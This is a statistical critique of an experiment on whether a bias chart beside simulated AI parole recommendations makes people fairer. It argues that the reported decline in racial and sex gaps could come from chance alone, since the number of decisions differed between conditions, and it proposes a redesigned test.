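The recommendations did not come from a real AI. The researchers balanced them so that they favoured no race or sex and were right half the time. They generated the charts with random numbers, half showing low bias and half showing high bias. A chart therefore gave no information about the recommendation beside it, and a participant who tried to correct the bias it displayed would have been correcting something that did not exist. The experiment could test whether such a chart makes people more even-handed in general, but not whether they can use an accurate one.

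Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. To measure fairness, Daish and colleagues calculated each participant's gap between Black and White candidates on five measures, including the share denied parole. They ignored the gap's direction, so a denial rate 25 points higher for Black candidates counted the same as one 25 points higher for White candidates. They then averaged the gaps across participants.

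The average racial gaps all fell from each condition to the next. After correcting for multiple tests, seven of the ten comparisons across race and sex were statistically significant, and the researchers describe "a clear, strong and significant reduction in bias". Participants correctly answered 65% of the questions about the amount of bias in the charts and 60% of those about its direction. Daish and colleagues infer that people were deliberately countering the AI's bias. But participants agreed with the recommendations about as often with the chart (57%) as without it (59%), and they found the system harder to use with the chart.

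### What coin tosses would produce

Each participant saw 4, 8 or 16 candidates of each race, depending on the condition. Someone who decided every case by tossing a coin would have no bias, but with only four candidates in each group, one extra denial changes a group's denial rate by 25 percentage points, so luck alone would often produce a large gap between the groups. With 16 candidates in each group, one extra denial changes the rate by only 6.25 points, and large gaps from luck are less common.

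The following calculation is this reference's own and does not appear in the study. For n candidates in each group, a coin-tosser's average gap, ignoring its direction, is:

average gap = C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ

C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. When n is 4, C(8, 4) is 70 and 4⁴ is 256, so the average gap is 70/256, or 27.3 points. The formula follows from one that Abraham De Moivre published in 1730, as Elezović recounts in *Absolute deviations of the binomial about a prescribed centre* (2026).

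| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates of each race | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Reported racial gap in denials (points) | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Average gap from coin tosses (points) | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

Chance alone could therefore produce the reported decline. The gap between men and women fell similarly, from 22.9 points to 18.8 and then 11.7.

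The expected gap still roughly halves between the first condition and the last if we drop the assumption that participants toss coins, which real participants did not do. For an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time and denies half the candidates, the expected gaps are about 2% smaller than with coin tosses. For an unbiased person who denies 30% of candidates at random, they are 24.7, 17.9 and 12.8 points.

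Gaps in error rates depend on even fewer decisions, because only half the candidates in each group had reoffended. If participants had decided by coin toss, the gaps in the share of reoffenders wrongly released would have averaged 37.5, 27.3 and 19.6 points. The reported racial gaps were 34.4, 26.0 and 19.8. One gap, the racial gap in wrongful denials, did fall faster than coin tosses would predict. It dropped from 39.6 points to 19.8 when participants received recommendations, before they saw the chart, which reduced it only to 17.0.

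Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common summaries of the differences between groups exaggerate them, especially when some groups are small. Chance can move a group's measured rate up or down, and measures based on absolute gaps count either shift as unfairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives an extreme example from COMPAS. One model's largest difference in error rates between racial groups was 1.000, the maximum possible, but fell to 0.296 without the groups of fewer than 30 people, which together contained only 8 of the 1,235 test records.

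Lum and colleagues propose subtracting the variation that chance would produce. A similar correction is possible here because chance adds a known amount to the average squared gap. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the typical racial gap in denials, measured as the square root of the average squared gap, was 35.4, 25.9 and 21.6 points in the three conditions. Coin tosses would give 35.4, 25.0 and 17.7. Subtracting the squares and taking the square root leaves estimated real gaps of about 0, 7 and 12 points. If people denied only 30% of candidates, the estimates become 14, 12 and 14. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the chart increased bias, but they give no sign that it reduced it.

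### The researchers' simulation

Daish and colleagues anticipated that the different numbers of decisions might matter, so before the study they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses randomly generated results to show what a design would produce. They report that the variability their design introduced was "non-significant" and that this increased their confidence in the design.

This would answer the objection if the simulation had tested absolute gaps for unbiased people, but the researchers do not say how their simulated participants made decisions, which measure they calculated, or how many results they generated. They may have tested accuracy, whose average does not depend on the number of decisions.

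The formula for coin tosses predicts that, in an experiment with 48 coin-tossers, the average absolute gap would fall by about 13 points between the first condition and the last. Given how much luck varies from person to person, this fall would be statistically significant in a standard test about 95% of the time. A simulation that showed no effect therefore probably tested something else or used assumptions that the researchers did not report.

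### A puzzling rise in precision

Daish and colleagues also report that the chart made denials more accurate. Average precision was 45.3% when people decided alone, 53.5% with recommendations, and 62.8% with recommendations and the chart. The first figure is surprisingly low, because half the candidates had reoffended and denying parole at random would be right about half the time.

For a person who judges equal numbers of reoffenders and others, precision follows from accuracy and the share of candidates they deny:

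precision = 0.5 + (accuracy − 0.5) / (2 × share denied)

Someone who is 60% accurate and denies half the candidates has a precision of 60%. Anyone whose accuracy is above 50% must have a precision above 50%. The average precision across participants can fall below 50% if a few people make one or two denials and get them all wrong, but an average of 45% would be unusual.

A likely cause is how the researchers scored people who denied nobody. Precision is undefined for them because there are no denials to judge, and the paper gives no rule for these cases. By default, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.precision_score* returns 0 in such cases and displays a warning, but Daish and colleagues do not say which software they used for this measure. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) warn in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* that mishandling undefined cases can make evaluations misleading.

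However, scoring precision as zero for participants who denied nobody parole cannot explain the whole shortfall. Given the reported standard deviation of 19.7 points, at most seven of the 48 participants could have had such zeros. Even with seven, the other 41 would have had an average precision of only 53%, although their accuracy would have been about 62%.

The figures make more sense if the researchers calculated precision separately for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and then averaged the results. Each of these groups had only two candidates when people decided alone, so participants would often have denied neither. Suppose someone denies 55% of reoffenders and 35% of other candidates, which makes them 60% accurate. If every group without a denial is given a precision of zero, this person's expected precision is 45% alone, 58% with recommendations and 62% with the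 chart, even though their behaviour never changes. This explanation is a conjecture, but it could be checked against the original decisions.

### How to repair the test

A new experiment should give people the same number of decisions in every condition, so that chance inflates the gaps equally. It should also measure signed gaps, such as the denial rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates. Gaps due to chance then cancel out, so the average gap for unbiased people is zero however many decisions they make.

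*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) did both when comparing individuals with groups of three. Each individual or group judged six defendants, and the researchers subtracted the result for White defendants from the result for Black defendants. Daish and colleagues based their measures on this study but removed the signs after a pilot, because real biases in opposite directions can also cancel out.

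If half the participants favour White candidates by 20 points and the other half favour Black candidates by 20 points, the average signed gap is zero even though everyone is biased. Researchers could detect this by reporting how much the signed gaps vary between participants, after subtracting the variation expected from chance. But the average matters most for training a model, because opposing biases cancel out when decisions are pooled, leaving the bias that participants share.

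The direction of the bias also matters for interpreting people's decisions. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people, on average, adjusted an algorithm's risk estimates up for Black defendants and down for White defendants. An absolute gap would not distinguish this pattern from its opposite.

The existing data could provide a better test. The researchers could repeatedly draw eight balanced decisions from each of the longer conditions, calculate the gaps, and compare the average with the gap when people decided alone. They could also compare each person's 16 decisions beside a high-bias chart with their 16 beside a low-bias chart. If people were responding to the amount of bias displayed, the two sets of decisions should differ.

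A new experiment would also need more people. With 32 decisions in each condition and chance variation like coin tosses, an experiment with 48 participants could reliably detect only changes of about 10 points or more in the average signed gap. Detecting a change of 5 points would take about 200 participants. Testing whether the chart helps people correct a biased AI would require biased recommendations and a chart that accurately describes their bias. Researchers could then train one model on the decisions made with the chart and another on those made without it, which Daish and colleagues did not do.
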